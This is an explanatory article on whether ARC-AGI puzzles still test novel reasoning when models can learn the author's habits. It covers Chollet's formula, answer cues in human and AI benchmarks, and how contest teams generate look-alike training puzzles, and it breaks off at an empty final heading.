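# Can Puzzles by a Known Author Still Test Novel Reasoning in AI Systems?

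## What must a puzzle do to test novel reasoning?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks measure how well a system does something it has practised. A smaller group uses puzzles meant to be new to whoever takes them, so that solving them requires reasoning rather than recall. The best known is ARC-AGI, a series that François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, began in 2019 under the name Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, now runs it.

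If Chollet writes another of these puzzles and shows it to nobody, no AI system can have seen it. But hundreds of his other puzzles have been on the internet for years, along with other people's solutions, and a system trained on them can already predict fairly well what such a puzzle will look like and what sort of rule it will use. Whether the unpublished puzzle is new to that system depends on what "new" means.

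### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC-AGI puzzle, or task, consists of pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. A task has two or more of these demonstration pairs, typically three, followed by a test input whose output is missing. The solver works out the rule from the pairs and draws the missing grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, while a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits.

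*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the benchmark, includes a task with a red shape and a blue shape. In each output, the blue shape is in the same place, and the red shape has moved towards it and stopped on contact. A solver compares input with output, notices which shape moved, guesses a rule, and checks it against the other pairs. The solver then applies the rule to the test input, where the shapes are in different positions. The grids are still pictures and no instruction mentions movement, so the solver has to come up with the idea that the output shows a later moment than the input.

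An answer counts only if the grid size and every cell are correct. A blind guess at a ten-by-ten output would succeed once in 10^100 tries, so luck plays little part. The current rules allow two attempts per test input, down from three in the 2019 paper.

Seeing movement in two still pictures takes some knowledge, and Chollet lists what the puzzles may assume. His list is based on Core Knowledge, a set of notions studied by the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke that children typically have before the age of four. The list includes the ideas that objects hold together, persist when covered, and affect one another by touching, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be ordered and added, and that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. It leaves out words and facts about the world. ARC Prize explains that a puzzle in English would put people who don't know English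 and AI systems without heavy training on text at a disadvantage that has little to do with reasoning.

Human trials offer some check that the puzzles keep to this list. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026). The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, often several in sequence. Each of its tasks was solved by at least two members of the public with no training. People take about 300 seconds a task on average, compared with 30 for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

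The public training tasks are meant to show solvers all the Core Knowledge that the hidden tasks require, so that everyone starts on an equal footing. The makers therefore set out to publish puzzles that resemble the hidden ones in what they require.

### Three senses of "new"

A *new item* is a puzzle that is new only in the weak sense that nobody has seen its particular grids. For example, the red shape may have a different outline and the blue one may sit in another corner, but red still moves until it touches blue. A solver who knows the rule only has to recognise it.

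A puzzle can also use a familiar format but have a *new rule* that the solver must discover. For example, the red-and-blue task might be followed by one whose output shows only the shape that appears most often in the input. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are designed for this kind of novelty. Chollet and colleagues say that every task follows a different logic and that it should not be possible to prepare for any of them in advance.

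A puzzle can also be new because it belongs to a *new kind of task*. Someone who has only solved grid puzzles and is given a game without instructions (the format of ARC-AGI-3) has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning. A grid puzzle cannot be new in this sense to a system trained on grid puzzles, however ingenious its rule.

The line between a new item and a new rule is blurry. Suppose that in one task, a red object moves until it touches a blue one and then turns blue. A solver who has met "move until contact" and "change colour on contact" separately only has to combine them. The combination is plainly a new rule for a five-year-old who has met neither, but it is closer to a new item for a system that has practised on thousands of pairings of such rules. So nobody can establish that a puzzle is new by inspecting the puzzle alone, because novelty depends on what the solver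 has met before. Keeping a puzzle secret guarantees that the item is new to the solver, but the rule may still be familiar.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper makes a similar distinction between two kinds of overfitting, which means doing well on a test through preparation that does not carry over to anything else. Task-specific overfitting comes from knowing the exact environments used in the test. Domain-specific overfitting comes from preparing for that type of environment, for instance by training on many similar ones generated by a program. This training can make a hidden item's rule much less new to the system, even if the developer never has access to the item.

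### Skill, and what it cost to get

Chollet's 2019 paper treats this kind of novelty as a matter of degree. Chollet argues that measuring skill alone hides how well a system generalizes, because developers can reach any level of skill by giving the system unlimited prior knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks relative to its prior knowledge, its experience during learning, and how far it had to generalize.

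The last quantity, generalization difficulty, is large when the rule that solves the test is far from the simplest rule that fits the demonstration pairs. Suppose the blue shape lies below the red one in every pair. The simplest rule that fits is then "move red down until it hits something". If blue lies to the right of red in the test input, that rule fails, and the solver needs one that goes beyond what was needed to fit the pairs.

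With the notation slightly simplified, the formula reads:

**I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]**

- I is the intelligence of the system over a chosen range of tasks.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill in question on a task, and ω (omega) is a weight that puts skill on different tasks on a common scale.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to skill θ. p(C) is the probability of that course, and Σ adds up the results over all such courses.
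- GD is generalization difficulty, P stands for priors and E for experience.

Chollet measures generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task at level θ. P is the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. E is the sum of the further shares that new data supply at each step of training; data that are irrelevant or repeat what the system knows add nothing. GD is the share that would still be missing given both the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

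An example with invented numbers, no weights and a single curriculum shows the effect. Two systems solve the same task equally well, and GD is 0.5 for both. The first began with a tenth of the solution and picked up another two tenths, so the task adds 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.67, to its total. The second began with the same tenth but picked up seven tenths from closely related puzzles, so the task adds 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.63. This is well under half of what the first system gets for the same performance, because the second had more relevant experience. If a system had the full rule from the start, it has nothing left to generalize, so GD is zero and the task adds nothing to its total, even if its answer is perfect.

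In this scheme, a language model's training on similar puzzles lowers the result whether it counts as experience or as priors. It counts as experience if measurement starts with the untrained network. If measurement starts when the trained model is given the test, the training counts as priors and also reduces GD.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, so it is more useful as a guide to building tests. If all solvers have the same priors (P) and experience (E), ranking them by skill (θ) also ranks them by intelligence in Chollet's sense. ARC-AGI tries to meet this condition by assuming only Core Knowledge and giving every solver the same few demonstration pairs. But a published score measures only θ, so it ranks systems by intelligence only if P and E are roughly equal across them. Heavy training on similar puzzles would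 break that condition, and nobody could tell from the score.

### Whose experience counts

Developers can also build their own knowledge into a system. Chollet uses the term system-centric generalization for a system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered, as when an image classifier correctly labels photographs outside its training set. This measure does not account for anything the engineer knew about the photographs and built in. Developer-aware generalization is stricter because it requires that neither the system nor its developer has encountered the situation before.

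The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, shows the difference. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that it searched by brute force through a library of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private tasks. The program had never been given those tasks before, so all of its successes were generalization in the system-centric sense. But a person wrote the library, presumably choosing operations that were often useful for the public puzzles, so in the developer-aware sense much of the credit belongs to that person.

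A language model's developer is a company, and its training data may contain many puzzles that no employee has looked at. The definition is useful only if it counts everything the company put into the model, knowingly or not. The ARC-AGI-3 organisers compare the standard they want to a person who walks into their testing centre having never heard of the test.

Chollet also distinguishes three levels of generalization. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task after extensive practice on it. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a wide family of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. These levels correspond roughly to the new item, the new rule and the new kind of task, and Chollet meant ARC to test broad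 generalization. If a system practices heavily on similar puzzles, ARC may become a test of local generalization, even though its puzzles have not changed.

### Chollet's cautions in 2019

Chollet anticipated at least part of this. The 2019 paper lists several weaknesses of ARC, including that the collection held only 1,000 tasks and might have some "conceptual overlap across many tasks". Overlap could allow shortcuts, methods that find the right answers without the intelligence the test is supposed to detect. Chollet's remedy was to keep adding tasks and to run public competitions on the private ones, because he expected competitors to find any shortcut quickly.

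Another admission on the list seems at least as important. Chollet had not measured how much generalization the evaluation tasks, together or individually, required of someone who knew the training tasks. The benchmark therefore had no value for the central quantity of the theory it was built on. If many hidden rules were recombinations of public ones, there was no way to tell from the paper how many. This is consistent with the later statement that every task has its own logic, since a thousand rules can all be different and still share most of their parts.

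More generally, nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted performance on anything else. Scoring each task as right or wrong discarded information. The puzzles also might not capture Core Knowledge properly, and psychologists themselves might not fully understand it.

Others have doubted the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tying general intelligence so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle risks measuring aptitude for that class. Only the objection about aptitude matters much here. A puzzle can test novel reasoning without settling what intelligence is, but not if it measures practice at puzzles of the same kind.

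### Scores near the ceiling

Until late 2024 this was mostly a theoretical worry, because AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI whatever they had trained on. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best Google and Anthropic models were less than three points behind. Small teams have been catching up on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four of them passed 85% in the results of 4 December; the best entry a year earlier scored 24%.

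The makers built all of these benchmarks to resist preparation. Systems that discover unfamiliar rules about as well as people do would probably get scores like these, but so would systems already familiar with most of the rules. The same model could also discover the rules of some puzzles and already be familiar with those of others. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that familiarity was already helping models on the first two versions, and that they could not say by how much.

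## What regular patterns do test authors leave behind?

Familiarity with a set of puzzles helps only if the puzzles have something in common. They usually do, because the people who write them have habits. Some habits produce *answer cues*, which point to the correct answer so directly that a test-taker can ignore the question. For example, a teacher might always make the correct option the longest. Other habits limit the *stock of rules*. If an author builds every number series from addition, doubling or alternation, someone who knows this has only three ideas to try, but still has to find the one that fits. *Format conventions*, such as the layout of an answer and the meaning of the symbols, reveal the least. Knowing them mostly prevents mistakes unrelated to the problem.

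### Answer cues in tests for people

Educational researchers call the skill of exploiting such patterns test-wiseness. *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* (Millman, Bishop and Ebel, 1965) includes the use of a test constructor's idiosyncrasies in this skill. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) presents a 24-question test, in two versions, that covers six cues, including the length of the correct option and the "convergence principle". This principle is to choose the option that has most in common with the others, since writers often make wrong options by varying the right one. A group of 39 new medical students averaged about 64% on one version and 66% on the other.

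Test authors may not notice the cues they leave. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, collected comments on a test with deliberately faulty questions. Seventh-grade pupils were good at working out answers from secondary clues, while teachers seemed unaware of giving any.

A test that contains cues can still be useful for comparing people. *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles* (1972) describes a social studies test in which half the questions had a cue, a grammatical fault or a fault of length. The faults made the questions easier, but the scores agreed with other measures of achievement and intelligence about as well as they did without the faults. Perhaps most pupils benefited to a similar degree. That explanation would not apply to two AI systems if only one had trained on the author's earlier questions.

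### Where authors put the right answer

People who write a single multiple-choice question put the right answer in a middle position up to three or four times as often as at an end, according to *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001). Test-takers who guess also favor the middle. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall on the two central positions. As a result, questions with the right answer in the middle are easier and separate strong examinees from weak ones less well.

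Publishers of large tests usually correct for this by balancing the answer key, so that each answer position is correct about equally often. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) describes the rules that Israel's national testing institute used for sections of 25 questions with four options. Each position had to be correct four to nine times, never more than three times in a row, and at least once in any stretch of about a dozen questions. Only about 17% of randomly generated keys satisfy these rules and a further guideline that a key should contain some short runs.

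The institute kept its rules secret, but rules like these leave traces in published answer keys. Bar-Hillel and Attali looked for them in ten SATs, the American university entrance test. They found no runs of exactly four right answers in the same position, though random placement would have produced about six. In each short section, every position held the right answer at least once. In a section of ten questions with five options, random placement would leave out at least one position about half the time.

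An examinee can exploit this with what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the Underdog strategy. The examinee answers every question they can, finds the position that has come up least often, and chooses it for all the remaining questions. Suppose an examinee is sure of eight answers in a ten-question section, two each at A, B, C and D. If every position is right at least once, E must be the answer to at least one of the last two questions. Choosing E for both gets at least one right, whereas random guessing would get 0.4 right on average.

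Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 test-takers at each of nine levels of knowledge. Those who knew half the answers guessed 26% of the remaining verbal questions correctly instead of 20%, which was worth about 14 points on a scale from 200 to 800. Across all levels the gain was 10 to 16 points, about 50% more than the estimated effect of coaching on the verbal score. Real examinees would gain this much only if they knew the trick and applied it consistently. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no test guide that taught it. However, a colleague, a mathematics professor, recalled using a variant when getting a perfect score in the quantitative part.

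The publishers had replaced the question writers' preference for putting correct answers in the middle with a pattern of their own. The Israeli institute switched to placing correct answers at random in 1999, and no method of guessing their positions does better than chance when placement is random.

### RAVEN: wrong options that point to the right one

The same thing can happen when a computer program writes the test. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938, consists of grids of pictures with the last picture missing, which the test-taker chooses from a set of options. In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a large collection of program-generated puzzles of this kind for training neural networks. Each puzzle has a three-by-three grid and eight options, so a random guess succeeds 12.5% of the time.

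RAVEN's program made each wrong option by randomly changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its size or colour. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues explain in *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) that a solver could therefore find the answer without looking at the grid, by picking the option with the most common attributes. The middle column below shows an invented set of this kind, and the right-hand column shows a repaired set for the same puzzle.

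| Option | RAVEN's method | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large grey hexagon | large grey hexagon |
| 2 | small grey circle | small black circle |
| 3 | small black hexagon | small black hexagon |
| 4 | small grey triangle | large black circle |
| 5 | small grey hexagon | small grey hexagon |
| 6 | small white hexagon | large grey circle |
| 7 | medium grey hexagon | large black hexagon |
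| 8 | small grey square | small grey circle |

In the set made by RAVEN's method, six options are small, six are grey and five are hexagons. The right answer is option 5, the small grey hexagon. The convergence principle works here too, and a machine can apply it by counting how many options share each feature.

Choosing the most common colour, size and shape among the options gives the right answer almost every time if each wrong option differs from the right one in exactly one attribute. Two options with the same wrong colour would then be identical, so each wrong colour can appear only once. The right colour appears in every option with an unchanged colour, so it is the most common unless all seven changes were to colour. The same applies to size and shape. If each change is equally likely to affect any of the three attributes, all seven affect the same one in about one in 700 puzzles.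 A solver that only counts would therefore score close to 100% on puzzles built exactly this way. A neural network has to learn this method from examples and may learn it imperfectly, but training rewards it as much as working out the rules.

Sheng Hu and colleagues repaired the options in a version called I-RAVEN, which they introduced in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network* (2021). Their method, the attribute bisection tree, starts from the right answer and doubles the set of options three times. In the example, the first step adds a small grey circle, which differs from the small grey hexagon only in shape. The second adds a large copy of each, and the third adds a black copy of all four. Every size, colour and shape then appears in four of the eight options, so counting produces a tie and the solver has to use the grid.

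### What the repair left in place

I-RAVEN still has only four rules for how an attribute can vary. Its value stays the same along a row, rises or falls by one or two at each step, has a third value that is the sum or difference of the first two, or takes the same three values in every row in a shifted order. In one puzzle that Camposampiero and colleagues print, with numbers in place of pictures, the values of one attribute are 3, 6, 4 in the first row and 4, 3, 6 in the second, and the third row begins 6, 4. Someone new to the test has to come up with the idea that every row contains the same three numbers, while someone who knows the four rules can try them in turn and arrive at 3.

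Knowing the list of rules also helps a solver tell which answer the author wants. While preparing the tests for *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues noticed that models sometimes found relations that held in the grid but were not among the four rules, such as relations between the binary forms of the numbers. So they gave the models answers to choose from instead of asking them to produce the missing panel, which steered the models towards the test's rules. A model that follows a valid but unlisted relation has reasoned about the puzzle, but may still get it wrong because it does not share the author's idea of a natural rule.

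In those tests, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.6% of the I-RAVEN puzzles and DeepSeek's R1 solved 80.6%. ARLC, a specialised program that learns its rules from training puzzles, solved 98.6%. ARLC's familiarity with the rules may explain part of the difference, but its designers also built it for this kind of reasoning.

A known rule can still be hard to apply. The I-RAVEN-X puzzles keep the four rules but have rows of ten panels and values up to 1,000. GPT-4, an older model, correctly predicted 73.6% of the attributes that followed a sum or difference on I-RAVEN, but 8.4% on I-RAVEN-X. The score for o3-mini fell from 74.4% to 60.8%.

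### Answer cues in current benchmarks

Models can also learn cues in ordinary language, though these are harder to describe than RAVEN's flaw. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right options in several benchmarks without showing it the questions. They then tested it on items it had not trained on.

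| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Before this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so much of its later success came from learning what right and wrong options in that benchmark look like. Some of these patterns come from GPT-4 Turbo, which MMLU-Pro's makers used to write extra wrong options. The extra options lowered the score from random guessing but also made the right options easier to pick out.

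Attempts to remove the cues have had mixed results. TruthfulQA v2 was itself such an attempt, reducing the number of options to two after outside researchers found that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations. Without seeing the question, models that have not trained on the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag than on the full HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. They caution that a model that can use such cues may not rely on them when it also sees the question.

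Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may not stop a stronger model from answering many of the others that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from an official Ukrainian examination for judges. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight attempts, which left 8,128. On these, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also from the options alone.

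GPT-5.6 is probably using some knowledge of the law here. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right option is "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the correct phrase without seeing the question. Memory of the published exam seems a less likely explanation. Ovcharov tested two other strong models for such memory, and they did no better on the questions whose wrong options they could reproduce.

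Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with right answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question then fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. This is no better as a fix, because a score reliably below chance means the options still carry information. The same test found no cues in LEXam, a set of Swiss law questions on which GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%. Its options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they cannot look right or wrong by themselves.

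Answer position still matters for models too. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the filtered Ukrainian questions, and A was right 29% of the time, so its 29.2% score is not good evidence of even slight skill at reading the options.

### Learning the habits of individual writers

The cues described so far belong to whole tests. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) investigated whether models also learn the habits of individual question writers. They used three collections of language questions written by paid online workers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, about science and common sense respectively, and a few workers wrote most of the questions in each. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

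Geva and colleagues first trained BERT, a 2018 language model, with and without a code identifying each question's writer. The code raised accuracy in all three collections, though the gain for CommonsenseQA could easily have been chance. They then held back all the questions by a group of five less prolific writers, trained on everyone else's, and compared the result with that of a random split of the same size. They did this for five such groups in each collection.

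| Collection | Writers | Accuracy without writer code | Accuracy with writer code | Change on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group of unseen writers. The other two collections gave mixed results.

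BERT could also often identify who had written a question. Geva and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a writer's questions that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer, who had written 24% of the questions. For MNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

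Geva and colleagues tested whether unseen writers' questions were simply harder. For each of the five most productive writers, they held back that person's questions from the training data, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into it while keeping its size constant. If difficulty were the only cause, accuracy on the remaining questions would have stayed about the same, but it quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Training on a small sample of a person's questions therefore made the others easier to answer. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, perhaps because it has far more questions and they are spread more evenly across its writers.

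BERT is tiny by current standards, and these effects may be larger or smaller in newer models. A similar effect may occur when a current model is the writer. Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 write new wrong options for 113 of the Ukrainian questions. Without seeing the question, Sonnet picked the right option 38.1% of the time, versus 27.4% with the human-written options. The sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real.

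Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. The first version of ARC-AGI does not follow this advice, since Chollet wrote both its public and its hidden puzzles.

### Which of these patterns can ARC-AGI have?

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 aren't multiple choice, so test takers can't get cues from the wrong options or from the position of the right one. They can still guess some features of the answer from the demonstration pairs. If every output is the same size as its input, for example, the missing output probably is too, though getting only the size right earns no credit.

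Removing the options can make a large difference. Chandak and colleagues tested a model on the same kind of mathematics problems with and without options, and compared both sets of results with those of a program that grades freely written answers. The multiple-choice results agreed with the program's at only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right on the multiple-choice test but wrong when it had to write the answer itself.

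ARC-AGI has format conventions, and its makers want solvers to know them. Chollet and colleagues say the public training tasks are there partly to demonstrate the format, and ARC-AGI-2 reuses 400 of them from the first version. One convention is the code that assigns a digit to each colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor this code, but the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI data were well represented in the model's training. Knowing the colours hardly helps with a puzzle, because a solver that takes 3 for blue can find the same rule. The colour references therefore don't show how much exposure to ARC-AGI data raised the model's score.

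The author's stock of rules could matter much more. Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles apply three operations in sequence. With invented numbers, a solver that knows the author draws on 50 operations has 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, sequences to consider, while one that has to allow for 500 operations has 125 million. Knowing the author's usual operations makes the search a thousand times smaller in this example, even if the exact sequence is new. A person or a language model would not try every sequence, but would still benefit from thinking of the likely ones first.

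Knowing the author's preferences could also settle ambiguous tasks. Suppose every demonstration output shows only the largest shape from the input, which is also the only shape with a hole. The rule could be to keep the largest shape or to keep the shape with a hole. If the largest shape in the test input is solid and a smaller one has a hole, the two rules give different answers, and only one matches the author's. This advantage is probably small in ARC-AGI. The two people who tried the first version's private tasks got almost all of them right, which would be unlikely if many were ambiguous, and a solver with two attempts can try both rules.

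Some evidence suggests that operations recur. The 2020 winner searched through a library of hand-written operations, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this approach remained dominant for the next three years. It could not have solved any hidden puzzles if they had all needed operations that nobody could foresee from the public ones. This fits the overlap between tasks that Chollet warned of in 2019.

But operations may recur because of the puzzles' subject matter rather than one author's habits. Chollet limited the puzzles to Core Knowledge, and anyone who writes grid puzzles about objects, contact, counting and symmetry will probably use movement, reflection and filling-in repeatedly. A solver that has learned these operations may have learned the knowledge Chollet openly assumes, or it may have learned which operations he likes to combine. Geva and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to distinguish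 these possibilities. Researchers could train a system on Chollet's public puzzles, then compare its scores on his hidden puzzles with its scores on equally hard puzzles that someone else has written from the same Core Knowledge list.

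## How can a model learn an author's style without seeing the hidden puzzles?

A language model can become familiar with ARC-AGI before anyone decides to train it on puzzles. Developers first pretrain the model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken largely from the web. Chollet's public tasks are on the web as files of digits, along with papers, forum threads and programs that solve the tasks. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) count 1,147 public tasks across ARC-AGI-1 and 2 in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, an account of their contest entry. That count includes 767 tasks from the first version that reappear in the second. In a typical file, the demonstration pairs come first and the answer to the test input comes last. A model that learns to predict the file therefore gets some practice at the puzzle, because the earlier pairs are its best guide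 to the final grid.

This practice does not seem to be enough on its own. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models in March 2026 still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had only been pretrained and did not reason before answering. This may be because the web contains many puzzles and answers but little about how to solve them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, remarks that almost nobody writes out their reasoning when they solve a visual puzzle.

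### o3 and the public training set

The post is mainly about OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of o3 had done far better on ARC-AGI-1 than any earlier system. It scored about 75%, according to the guide *Navigating ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" and explained that OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much it had helped.

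The post's author argued that the training turned ARC-AGI into a test of remembered rules. Other language models had not trained on such puzzles in the same way, so comparing their scores with o3's was misleading. The author also objected that people had to choose these puzzles for o3 to practise on. If o3 needed the same help with every unfamiliar kind of work, it would not be generally intelligent. The author suspected that OpenAI would have published a result for an o3 not trained on the puzzles if that result had been nearly as good.

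Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the public training set exists for training and that OpenAI had not used all of it. Another said that nobody had complained about the previous champion, which trained only on ARC puzzles and did so during the test. But this reader thought that generating millions of training examples was arguably cheating. OpenAI employees said that the public tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they had done no extra tuning for the benchmark. The author apologised for the accusation of cheating but maintained that the scores were not comparable.

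OpenAI followed the rules, but the author is right about comparisons. In Chollet's formula, the 300 tasks count as experience, and a model that reached 75% without them would have shown more intelligence. The size of the effect is unknown. The same preview later scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and assumes the same Core Knowledge, so knowing the format and Core Knowledge helped it little once the rules became harder.

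### Turning 400 tasks into millions

Three hundred puzzles are very few for machine learning, so contest teams look for ways to make more. The easiest is to alter existing ones. A grid can be in any of eight orientations (four rotations, each with a mirror image), and ten colours can be reassigned in 3,628,800 ways, so one puzzle has up to about 29 million versions. The ARChitects (2025), who won the 2024 contest, list ARC-specific alterations among the key ideas of their system. Training on these versions teaches a model that the same rule can appear in any orientation and any colours.

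Michael Hodel's Re-ARC also changes the contents of the grids. It has a separate hand-written program, called a generator, for each of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. A generator for the task with the red and blue shapes would draw two shapes with random outlines in random places, move the red one until it touches the blue one, and save the grids before and after as a pair. As Nguyen and Trinh point out, the generators give unlimited new instances of 400 known rules but no new rules. A model trained on them should get better at recognising those rules, but on a hidden puzzle with a different rule, the training can help only with the parts that rule shares with the known ones.

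BARC, another collection, does add rules. To build it, a language model wrote new programs based on 100 to 160 existing ones that solve public training tasks. This produced about 400,000 puzzles, each with a Python program that solves it. BARC's makers trained two kinds of solver on these puzzles. One writes a program that turns the inputs into the outputs, and the other produces the missing grid directly.

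The new rules derive from Chollet's. If he often uses symmetry and rarely uses counting, the starting programs will probably do the same, and so may the puzzles that a model bases on them. The model doesn't need to see a hidden task to produce something close to one.

### NVARC: doing the reasoning in advance

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, two NVIDIA researchers who won the 2025 contest as NVARC, relied heavily on look-alike puzzles. Their system had to run without internet access on four modest graphics processors, with twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks. That allowed about twelve minutes per task on each processor, too little for the long reasoning of large models. According to NVIDIA, the team moved all the complex reasoning into preparing the training data. The team used open models to break puzzles down into concepts and generate new puzzles in stages. *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2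 2025* lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which the team expanded to 3.2 million by making altered copies. The training data also included Re-ARC and two other collections of grid puzzles.

They used these data to train a language model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. When this model met a hidden task, it went through several steps, which Nguyen and Trinh describe for the version that the team later released:

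1. The system makes 128 copies of the task's demonstrations in different orientations and colours and briefly trains the model on them. This is test-time training, which adjusts a model to the puzzle in front of it.
2. It shows the model the test input in 16 versions and collects the output grids that the model considers likely.
3. It turns these candidates back to the original orientation and colours, and checks how likely the model finds each one in eight further versions.
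4. It submits the two candidates with the best combined results.

NVIDIA writes that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns", though Chollet meant the puzzles to require more than this. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so even with more than 100,000 look-alike puzzles to train on, a model of this size still failed about three quarters of them.

### When look-alikes don't help

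Other teams have produced even more puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of more than 2.3 million, made with methods such as symmetry operations and cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to their neighbours. But an experiment by Nguyen and Trinh suggests that the number of puzzles may matter less than how closely they resemble the ones in the test.

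Nguyen and Trinh wrote a program that assembled 12,000 rules, 30 times as many as Re-ARC, and made 95,993 puzzles from them. The program checked that each rule behaved differently from the others and that each puzzle's pairs ruled out the most similar alternatives. Nguyen and Trinh then trained the released NVARC model further and tested it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

| Further training | Semi-private score |
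|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| Real public tasks | 31.72% |
| Real public tasks and all 95,993 generated puzzles | 28.61% |

The generated puzzles seem to have cancelled out the gain from the real ones. The differences are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs of the same system, which is about two points. Still, in Nguyen and Trinh's tests, no model trained on their generated puzzles beat the one trained on real tasks alone.

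These puzzles did not look much like Chollet's. Every input had six colours and a strip along one edge that showed what each colour stood for. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The typical input was about twice as large. So a wide variety of rules may not help much if the puzzles don't follow the author's habits. Alternatively, the NVARC model may have already learned most of what it could from synthetic puzzles.

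After training on ARC puzzles, versions of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 30% to 33% of the public evaluation inputs in single attempts but only three to five of 30 generated puzzles. The generated puzzles' larger grids explain some of the gap, and nobody has checked whether people can solve these puzzles.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

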